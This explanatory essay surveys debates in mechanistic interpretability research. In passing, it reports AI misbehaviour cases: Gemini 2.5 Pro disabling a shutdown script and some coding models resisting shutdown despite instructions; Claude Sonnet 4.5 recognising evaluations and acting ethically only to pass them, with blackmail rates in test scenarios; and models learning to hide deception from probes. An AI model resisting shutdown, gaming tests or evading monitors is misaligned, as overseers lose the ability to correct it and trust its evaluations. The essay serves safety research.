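The team now starts from what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help with future AI systems, such as stopping them from behaving differently when tested. Nobody can work on future systems yet, so the team picks a proxy task, such as trying to stop a current model that already does this. Success on a good proxy task would convince the researchers that they had got closer to the North Star.

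In the first half of 2024 the team kept improving how well its sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations, but Nanda said he didn't learn much from it. Perfect reconstruction would have been wonderful, but nobody knew how much a somewhat smaller error helped. The team learnt far more once it asked what the autoencoders could do.

Proxy tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might get a perfect score by catching models that write "I should lie now", yet miss every model that lies strategically. The team therefore tells researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task without achieving what they want, and to change the task when that happens.

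It also tells them to try the simplest methods first, even if those don't involve looking inside the model. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems when it learnt that asking for the next problem would shut it down. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like an attempt at self-preservation. The researchers read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they told it that shutdown took absolute priority, it always complied. They stopped there, without examining a single activation. (Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

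Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this approach. The team suggests exploring for a limited time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for an objective test of what they found. The test can be as simple as correctly predicting what an intervention will do. The team wants exploration to begin in a "robustly useful setting", one that resembles future systems in important ways, such as a reasoning model or a deployed model that has behaved badly.

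Toy models, very small language models such as GPT-2 Small, and constructed model organisms don't count as such a setting. They are all artificial enough that a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that won't appear anywhere else. Google DeepMind's team accepts that people can do great projects on them, but wants a convincing North Star and proxy task before the work starts. The modular addition project would have had trouble meeting that condition. Its predictions about ablations were objective and correct, but Nanda only worked out why the project mattered for safety after he had begun it.

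One commenter thought this was too hard on artificial models. Researchers can sometimes get a current model to reveal a secret by making its answer begin with words like "My secret is", but this may work only because today's models don't recognise the trick. Training a model to recognise it could help show whether the trick would work on a more capable model, and might be more informative than any test on an ordinary model. The person who replied agreed that artificial models are useful for testing a specific prediction, but doubted that simply exploring them would lead to many discoveries that generalise.

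### Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour before its release. The measured rate fell unexpectedly to 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical option in order to pass.

A more realistic test would be the obvious solution, but realistic tests are hard to write. Models can recognise text written by a language model, for example, which rules out most of the cheap ways of producing them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations instead. As Nanda describes it, the researchers took one prompt along the lines of "you're in a test" and another along the lines of "you are talking to a real user". The difference between the activations for the two prompts gives a steering vector:

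*v* = *h*(test) − *h*(real user)

They then subtracted this vector from the model's activations during the tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

A single pair of prompts was enough to repair a test that had stopped working. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although Google DeepMind's team says it would have predicted in 2024 that they would make this kind of steering easier. The Anthropic researchers also had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside Sonnet. Nanda concluded that the long pursuit of near-complete understanding had been useless for this problem.

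The team points out that the 8% figure could be confounded, because the vector may represent more than awareness of being tested. If it also contains concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it might cause bad behaviour that Sonnet would never show in normal use. The team doesn't think that happened here, but says it is important to check. The team also says the model may be recognising fiction rather than tests.

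Lindsey told the team that several steering vectors completely stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested, without making it more likely to attempt blackmail in the test scenario. A model can evidently stop talking about a test and still behave as if it were in one, and the measured blackmail rate depends on which vector the researchers use. The experiment is good evidence that the original 0% couldn't be trusted, but much weaker evidence that the true rate is 8%.

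The researchers could repair the test without knowing in detail what their vector changed, but they would need that knowledge to be sure what the repaired test was measuring. A fuller explanation of the model is one way to get it.

### Readable structure and a long tail

The team explains its mixture of successes and failures with a picture Nanda had sketched in his 2024 talk. On this view, networks have some legible structure, which shows the main factors behind their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics, which also affect their performance. Interpretability has worked where researchers concentrated on the legible part, but has made little progress on the tail. The team is willing to ignore the tail, or to put limits on how much it can matter, and to accept an incomplete understanding. It says its change of course doesn't depend on this picture being right.

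The picture fits the language models' arithmetic fairly well, because formulas could replace only part of that calculation. It may also explain why the addition network was a poor guide, since weight decay had left it with very little tail.

Partial methods may be enough for safety if deception is in the part of a model that researchers can understand, as Nanda suggested in 2024. But Greenblatt's point about GPT-3.5 suggests that what separates the most capable models from weaker ones may be in the last few per cent, which researchers understand least.

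### Gao's defence of the ambitious goal

Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's study of sparse autoencoders in GPT-4, responded to the shift towards partial interpretability on 5 December 2025 in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares partial methods to looking for a bug by printing a few values, rerunning the program and guessing. Each run gives a little information, which may be misleading. With a debugger, a programmer can see what the program is doing and often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao expects deep understanding to help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, as they may when a model could be either scheming or honest.

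His other reason is that future AI systems will probably be very different from today's. Someone who fixes a model without knowing why the fix works can't tell when the fix will stop working. An explanation might at least give them some warning.

Gao denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values their explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test developed at Redwood, swaps in activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. Researchers therefore use easier ones, and Gao measures progress by how strict a test their explanations can pass. He admits that this gives people little reason to choose a hard test, because their results will look no more impressive than earlier ones.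 He wants the field to value rigour more.

Google DeepMind's team thinks that ambitious work should also have to show results on tasks. Gao disagrees, and would count a more faithful explanation as progress even if nobody could do anything new with it yet.

His main evidence comes from weight-sparse transformers. In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to many other parts of the model. In a weight-sparse one, training forces most of the weights to be exactly zero, so each part has few enough connections for a person to trace.

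Gao compares the results with a well-known circuit that researchers found in GPT-2 Small in 2022. That circuit identifies the indirect object in sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary".

| | Indirect-object circuit (2022) | Weight-sparse circuits (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An existing language model | New models trained to have few connections |
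| Size of circuit | More than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each | About half a dozen channels and neurons |
| MLP layers | Left unexplained | Neurons included in the circuit |
| Replacement for everything else | Averages over prompts for the task | Averages over all the training text |

The older circuit therefore has more than 1,500 attention channels, over 200 times as many parts as a typical weight-sparse one. Gao says a day's work is often enough to fully understand one of the new circuits. The last row of the table also matters, because averages over prompts for the task still contain whatever those prompts share, such as the presence of two names, so parts outside the circuit can still help the model do the task. Averaging over all the training text removes most of that help.

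The comparison has limits, most of which Gao states himself. The behaviours are only roughly similar in complexity. The 2022 researchers explained a model someone else had built, while Gao's team built models to be easier to explain. He guesses that his methods could be extended to existing models. Random neurons and connections in the sparse models are much less readable than those in the circuits his team chose to isolate, and the ablations are a weaker test than full causal scrubbing.

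Gao also accepts that the method can't scale to frontier models by itself. His next target is an interpretable model as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. He hopes studying it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. This is close to the original hope for toy models, except that his models learn from real text. If small models contain patterns that recur in larger ones, each step will make the next easier. The arithmetic studies give some reason to expect recurring patterns, but they also show that a familiar pattern can be part of a different algorithm.

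### Whether anyone could understand a whole model

A commenter on Gao's post doubted that humans can fully understand a model. If full understanding means that one person can answer any question about the model, nobody could hold enough information, because a model contains so much detail about the world. Looking up only the details relevant to a question wouldn't make the answer certain, because the person would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the model changes it, which requires all the detail again.

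Gross and colleagues faced a version of this problem even with small networks, because their proofs had to assume the worst case for anything their explanations left out.

The commenter then considered a more modest goal, which was to use deep understanding to get answers much more reliable than any that partial methods can offer, though never certain. They had once been more hopeful about this goal, but self-repair and similar effects had made it look difficult in practice. They also didn't see why anyone would still call it ambitious. But they liked most of the research described as ambitious, and thought much of it was more likely than other work to remain useful for very different AI systems.

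Another commenter defended the larger goal by considering what happens when a probe detects deception and developers train the model until the probe stops reacting. The training may have removed the deception or taught the model to hide it from the probe. Every method that relies on such a signal has this weakness to some degree. Researchers who understood where the deception came from could correct the cause and would depend less on the signal.

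One reader proposed going back to toy models and fully understanding those with one layer, then two, then four, and offered to help start a laboratory to do it. This is almost the opposite of what the DeepMind team recommends, and it would directly test whether understanding models of one size helps researchers understand the next size up.

### Curiosity and measurement

In a comment on the Google DeepMind post, AI safety researcher Richard Ngo objected to how the team chooses its projects. He argued that asking in advance how research will have an impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. In his view, Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics or evolution would change the world, and considering only plans that might work within ten years would hardly have helped them. He sees ambitious interpretability as an attempt at fundamental science and pragmatic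 interpretability as more like engineering, and he worries that the pragmatic work could drift into producing evidence to persuade politicians and the heads of AI companies.

Newton and Darwin are not a fair sample of curious people, since nobody remembers those whose questions led nowhere. A commenter also replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, which could substantially reduce AI risk even if no one ever deeply understands intelligence. Ngo thinks such work helps only with luck and can also do harm. He later clarified that he was not calling pragmatic interpretability a central example of researchers giving up on alignment.

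The DeepMind team acknowledges that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to keep doing it, though its members disagree about how much to do. They argue that researchers already favour this work because they enjoy it, so the next person to join the field will probably do more good by working on a concrete task. They find it hard to tell how many people are actually working on complete reverse-engineering.

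If researchers judge all work by how well it does on tasks, they may drop work that taught people something about networks but lost to a simple baseline. Research that uses a model's internals is slow and expensive, and on a task it is compared with methods that skip that effort. In the shutdown experiment, for example, asking Gemini to put shutdown first solved the problem, so nobody needed to find out how the model weighs one instruction against another. The same concern applies to some newer tools that train one language model to describe another's activations in words. Such a tool might do well on a task even if some of the reasoning it describes never took place.

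The Google DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can itself be about understanding. For example, Anthropic's exercise in which teams searched for a flaw planted in a model comes close to testing whether anyone understands what is going on inside it. For work that aims to explain something, the DeepMind team will accept any correct prediction that isn't trivial. This answers much of the objection, provided that the prediction doesn't also have to beat a method that takes less work. But the team requires comparisons with baselines when the contribution is a new method, and it thinks most contributions to safety are new methods.

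The DeepMind team holds up Lindsey's work on Sonnet as an example to follow, but Lindsey himself is wary of relying too much on tasks. He finds them useful for checking final results but not particularly helpful along the way. The steering experiment began when his team wondered what would happen if Sonnet thought it was talking to real users, and they noticed that it blackmailed more. In another project he supervised, researchers spent a month or two exploring what makes up a model's "Assistant" character before they found a direction in its activations that they could use to test resistance to jailbreaks. The DeepMind team replies that Lindsey's group has unusually good judgement and early access to new frontier models, so other researchers shouldn't expect the same success from exploring as freely.

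### A divided field

The field as a whole did not follow the DeepMind team, which had not asked every researcher to switch. Its post describes ambitious reverse-engineering as one bet among several and says the team is not calling for that research to stop. The team would welcome a complicated method from such research if it demonstrably worked. Under its own new approach, the team has examined transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's training and found that the model showed some awareness of being tested and signs of something like frustration.

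Gao said that OpenAI's interpretability team does not necessarily share his views. Anthropic does not fit neatly into either the pragmatic or the ambitious camp. The DeepMind team regards Lindsey's audits of Claude as some of the best pragmatic work, while Gao lists Anthropic's circuit tracing as an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on frontier models. Amodei wrote in 2025 that recent breakthroughs gave the company "a real chance of success". Greenblatt fears that Anthropic has been counting on interpretability to solve more safety problems than the field's progress justifies, though he and Shlegeris say that some Anthropic staff are much more cautious.

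Work on ambitious interpretability continued into 2026. ARC published AlgZoo in January, and a retrospective on a workshop about applying statistical physics to ambitious interpretability appeared in June. Shlegeris still considers interpretability research worthwhile, but not for the reasons that first drew Redwood to it. He and Greenblatt complain that the field has quietly changed its goals. People once talked about decoding entire models into understandable code, and Greenblatt wonders whether they have given up on that.

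Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, has not given up on ambitious reverse-engineering. In 2025, its *On Optimism for Interpretability* rejected the idea that AI has to be a black box. It aimed for models that people design deliberately, with tools to find the cause of a fault and repair it precisely. Like earlier optimists, it argued that networks should be easier to study than living things, and it guessed that fewer than 150 people worldwide were working on interpretability full-time. On this view, slow progress may be due more to how little effort the problem has received than to how hard it is.

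Goodfire's stated reasons for optimism include the finding that language models arrange numbers along helices, which lets them add by "an elegant rotation-based algorithm". There is good evidence for the helices but much weaker evidence for the rotation.

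## How much a toy success should change expectations

In September 2023 Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, said the modular addition network was the only reverse-engineering result he could think of that had convinced him. He was debating Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who had published a long critique of the field a month earlier. The moderator, Mateusz, posted a transcript as *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. Segerie didn't dispute the addition result, but he thought it would be easier to write a system comparable to a large language model from scratch than to reverse-engineer one. Bushnaq thought reverse-engineering one would be no harder than many scientific problems people have already solved.

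People who agree about what a toy model does can still disagree about what it implies for a frontier model. Part of their disagreement is about probabilities, and writing them down makes it easier to see where people differ.

### Likelihood ratios

How strongly a result supports a claim depends on how probable the result was if the claim is true, and how probable it was if the claim is false. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio. To update a belief, one writes it as odds and multiplies:

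odds after = odds before × P(result | claim true) / P(result | claim false)

A ratio of 1 leaves the belief where it was, however impressive the result.

The probabilities in the examples below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. In the first example, someone thinks there is a 50% chance that trained networks can contain readable algorithms. If they can, this person thinks researchers had a 60% chance of finding a clear case in a small network. If they can't, any reported case would be a mistake, and the person puts the chance of one at 2%. A reported case is therefore 30 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the person's estimate from 50% to about 97%.

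Now suppose the same person starts with a 10% belief that researchers can explain frontier models almost completely. They might put the chance of success on a tiny network at, say, 0.95 if that belief is true and still at 0.8 if it is false, because a tiny network is so much easier to explain. The ratio of those chances is 1.19, which moves the odds from 1:9 to 1.19:9 and raises the belief to about 12%.

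The second calculation depends mostly on the 0.8. Someone who had put the chance at only 0.4 would get a ratio of 2.4 and end up at 21%. An estimate of 0.4 would have been defensible in early 2022, when researchers had very few well-understood examples outside low-level vision. A result can easily seem unsurprising once you've read it, so anyone who made no forecast beforehand should be a little suspicious of their own 0.8.

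The ratios for several successes can be multiplied together only if each success is a separate surprise. Twenty such successes, each with a ratio of 1.19, would raise a 10% belief to 78%. But after one group has explained modular addition, both optimists and sceptics expect someone to explain the next small arithmetic network, so the ratio for that success is closer to 1.

### Choosing the task afterwards

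So far the calculation assumes that researchers picked one network and then found out whether they could explain it. They may instead have tried several and written up the one that worked.

Suppose that researchers have a 0.6 probability of finding a clean explanation of any one toy task if the hopeful view of large models is right, and a 0.3 probability if it is wrong. Success on a task fixed in advance is then twice as likely if the hopeful view is right, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. If researchers try ten tasks and readers learn only that at least one worked, the probability of that result is 1 − 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or 0.9999, if the hopeful view is right and 1 − 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or 0.97, if it is wrong. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.03. The calculation for ten tasks treats the outcomes as independent on either view.

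| What readers learn | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The one task fixed in advance worked | 2 | 18% |
| At least one of ten tasks worked | 1.03 | 10.3% |
| Exactly six of ten worked | 6.8 | 43% |
| Exactly three of ten worked | 0.16 | 1.7% |

The full count is worth far more than the best result, and it can lower the belief as well as raise it.

Selection is a serious problem when toy successes are used to predict what will work on large models. Modular addition was not a random choice, since an earlier plot of such a network's weights had already hinted at readable structure. Segerie (2023) argues in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that researchers likewise chose to study induction heads because they were easy to study. Selection matters less for the claim that readable algorithms exist, because one genuine example is enough to establish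 it, however many attempts failed first.

One remedy is to publish the number of attempts, as Michaud and colleagues did when they reported correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks. Another is to have someone other than the solver choose the task. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* are small trained networks that the lab releases monthly for other people to reverse-engineer. One counts the distinct symbols in a list of ten. The solver can't pick a convenient task, although the lab still can. The puzzles would measure a success rate only if people also reported the ones they gave up on.

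A commenter on Segerie's post proposed a harder test: pick parts of a large model at random and see how well anyone can explain them. The commenter thought existing explanations did very badly even though researchers had chosen what to explain. Decent results on random parts would have been much more encouraging, even if each part took a lot of work. In this test, researchers don't choose the tasks and don't have to extrapolate from a small model to a large one, so success should raise expectations far more than solving another toy model.

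### Critics of small and selected cases

Segerie began his critique by rereading a series of posts that Stephen Casper had written earlier in 2023. Casper judged interpretability as an engineer would, by whether it gives people tools that work better than the alternatives. He accepted the addition result and thought the analysis was thorough enough to leave little room for doubt, but he objected to the kind of problem it studied. Toy tasks have simple solutions that a person can think of and then look for in the weights, whereas people use neural networks for problems that nobody can write down a solution to. Casper thought the difficult part of interpretability was coming up with the right hypothesis, which toy tasks let researchers skip.

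This is only partly fair to modular addition. Nanda did not think of the rotation algorithm until he found it in the network. *An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* describes how an even simpler network, with a single MLP layer, does the task. The article calls it surprising that this construction took so long to find, given how many people had looked at the problem over 18 months. So the hypothesis wasn't trivial. But that is hardly encouraging for large models, because this network was hard to understand even without superposition. The article also treats the difficulty as a reason to be less sure that crisp explanations of large models are possible.

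One reply to Casper was that in many sciences, theories from toy problems later helped with real ones. Casper agreed that this happens, but he thought these toy problems were qualitatively easier than real ones. He compared them to having people write small programs for search or modular addition as a step towards machines that write programs. He also said that toy work should at some point produce competitive tools, and that he had seen no clear trend towards this in six years.

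Segerie added a complaint about double standards. In 2023, other researchers found prompts that broke the safeguards of leading language models without studying the models' internals. Given the AI safety community's excitement about toy models and cherry-picked problems, he suspected it would have "gone wild" if interpretability researchers had achieved the same result by studying internals. He also took the difficulty of small cases as a warning. In one project on induction heads in a two-layer model, researchers refined their hypothesis four times and recovered 86% of the model's performance, but still did not expect to reach a description that people could fully understand.

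Segerie had warned readers that he was erring on the side of strong claims, and many of them pushed back. Some argued, as Ngo later did to Google DeepMind, that nobody can see the uses of a breakthrough before it happens. Another reader said that most of the post amounted to calling existing work unimpressive, and that researchers could do better work. That is a reasonable answer to the charge that interpretability can't succeed. But if we can learn little about future methods from the failures of 2023's methods, we can also learn little from their successes, including modular addition.

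In the debate, Segerie argued that language, unlike addition, is not an algorithmic task. Linguists' descriptions of language are still incomplete after decades of work, and any definition of an everyday object has counterexamples. Bushnaq replied with an argument that didn't rely on toy models. When a network has more weights than training examples and still does well on new inputs, he said, the function it has learnt must have a short description. A polynomial with as many coefficients as GPT-3 has weights could fit the same training data but would be useless on anything else. He expected researchers to find the short description once they stopped treating neurons as its basic units.

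The addition network is a good example of this, since it has far more weights than training examples and a short formula describes most of what it does. But anyone who already accepted Bushnaq's argument would have expected something like that, so the network shouldn't have changed their expectations much. Segerie called Bushnaq's argument one of the best he had heard for interpretability, but pointed out that a short description may not be one people can understand. It may not be short by human standards either. The commenter who proposed testing random parts guessed that a full explanation of a model with a trillion weights would need at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, even if human concepts made it a thousand times shorter than the model.

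Some of Segerie's evidence is now out of date. He said that researchers had found no new chess ideas inside AlphaZero, but the later project that Nanda admired found one, and AlphaZero is not a toy model.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, attacked the goal more directly. They regard large AI models as complex systems, like the weather or a mind, whose behaviour comes from a huge number of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise study large patterns of activity instead of neurons and circuits. They argue that if a paragraph could explain the behaviour of a frontier model, whose weights take up terabytes, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. Shortening the explanation also means dropping unusual cases, which are often the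 dangerous ones.

Their argument is compatible with the success in reverse-engineering the addition network. The network's behaviour can be described in a paragraph, and a far smaller program can do the same job. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if there were simple rules for spotting a pedestrian in an image, people would have solved the problem long ago. Addition does have simple rules, which people found long ago. A sceptic of this kind would have thought the toy success very likely and can accept it without changing their mind about anything else.

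Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record in their AI Frontiers article. In 2023 a DeepMind team applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. The team needed months of intensive work to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". The Chinchilla result is better evidence about scaling than any toy result, because it comes from a large model. But the field's record only covers methods tried by 2025, and the complex-systems argument is an analogy with fields like biology, where researchers study cells molecule by molecule as well as from the top down.

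Peter Park raises a different doubt in *The limited upside of interpretability*. He thinks the only efficient way to predict what a complex agent will do in an environment may be to run it there, so even a detailed reading of its internals might not give reliable predictions. The addition network can't help settle this, because it has no environment and answers one question at a time.

### Reasons to give toy results more weight

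Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, distinguishes two sceptical positions. Some sceptics believe that performance and interpretability inherently conflict in neural networks, while others believe only that explanations become unusable as systems grow more complex. The addition network is evidence against the first view, because it performs almost perfectly and has a readable algorithm, but it doesn't challenge the second. How much credit the result deserves for refuting sceptics therefore depends on how many of them held the first view, which nobody seems to have counted.

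The result also changed what people could reasonably assume about other networks. In the discussion under Segerie's post, one commenter brought up a network that had learnt to predict Othello moves. Researchers had found that it keeps an internal record of the board and uses it. The commenter admitted that the network might produce this record with something like a big lookup table, but pointed to modular addition and induction heads as evidence that networks learn genuine algorithms at least some of the time. This is a modest and sound use of the toy result, because it makes the algorithmic explanation of the Othello network more credible without settling the question.

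A second defence of toy models is that they let researchers test whether their methods work, which matters even if toy results say little about success on frontier models. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe a study of the language model BERT in which the sentences that most strongly activated one neuron seemed to follow a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished with a different set of sentences. In a network with 12,769 possible inputs, researchers can check all of them and catch this kind of mistake immediately. Toy problems also cost less to study, allow more people to work on them, and can isolate one difficulty at a time. If a method gives wrong answers where the right ones are known, researchers have little reason to trust it on a larger model. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the larger model may contain difficulties that the test left out.

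The third defence is that small models may teach people how to understand bigger ones, as Gao hopes his sparse models will. Induction heads are better evidence for this than modular addition. Potts credits their discovery in very small language models with leading to better state space models, a family of alternatives to the transformer.

Potts is less encouraging about safety. In 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. As far as the public knows, people noticed this from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without analysing its circuits. Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to. He also wants researchers to study problems that matter, not only toy problems that they hope someone else will build on. Casper had asked for something similar.

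He ends with a list of subjects once dismissed as obscure, including neural networks and, before modern encryption, number theory. The list is a fair warning against writing off a whole field, but it also has the selection problem, because it doesn't show how many dismissed subjects stayed useless.

### When a toy model resists explanation

The illustrative probabilities also determine what a failure would have meant. Suppose that researchers had tried hard and never explained any small network.

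| Claim | Before | After a toy success | After a toy failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks can contain readable algorithms | 50% | 97% | 29% |
| Researchers can explain frontier models almost completely | 10% | 12% | 3% |

A toy success should raise confidence in the first claim more than a failure should lower it, because researchers who fail may just have looked in the wrong place. For the second claim, a success should raise confidence only a little and a failure should lower it a lot, because explaining a tiny network is close to a precondition for explaining a huge one.

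ARC makes this argument about its own small networks. It thinks that fully understanding a network with a few hundred weights will probably have to become "pretty easy" before anyone fully understands a language model with billions. That hasn't happened, and in an August talk, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described such small networks as remarkably hard to interpret fully.

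Lowering the belief to 3%, as in the table, would be an overreaction to this failure, though. Researchers have explained some small networks and failed to explain others, and even an optimist should have expected some failures. ARC also says that the field has put too little effort into fully understanding slightly complex models, and ARC's standard for an explanation is unusually strict. If an optimist would have given a failure like this a probability of 0.5, and a pessimist 0.9, the ratio is 0.56 and a 10% belief falls to about 6%. That is still a bigger change than the rise from 10% to 12% after the original success.

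A failure is also weaker evidence if the small network is hard to interpret for a reason that doesn't apply to large ones. The addition network had capacity to spare, while a network with 432 weights may have to use each weight for several purposes. Language models have enormous capacity but also an enormous amount to store, so it isn't obvious which of the two networks they resemble more.

The weight of a failure also depends on how much effort people have made. If one team fails to explain a network after a few months, an optimist can easily say that nobody has found the right approach yet. That would be much less plausible if many capable groups had worked on ARC's networks for years and still couldn't explain them, and the ratio should then be well below 0.56.
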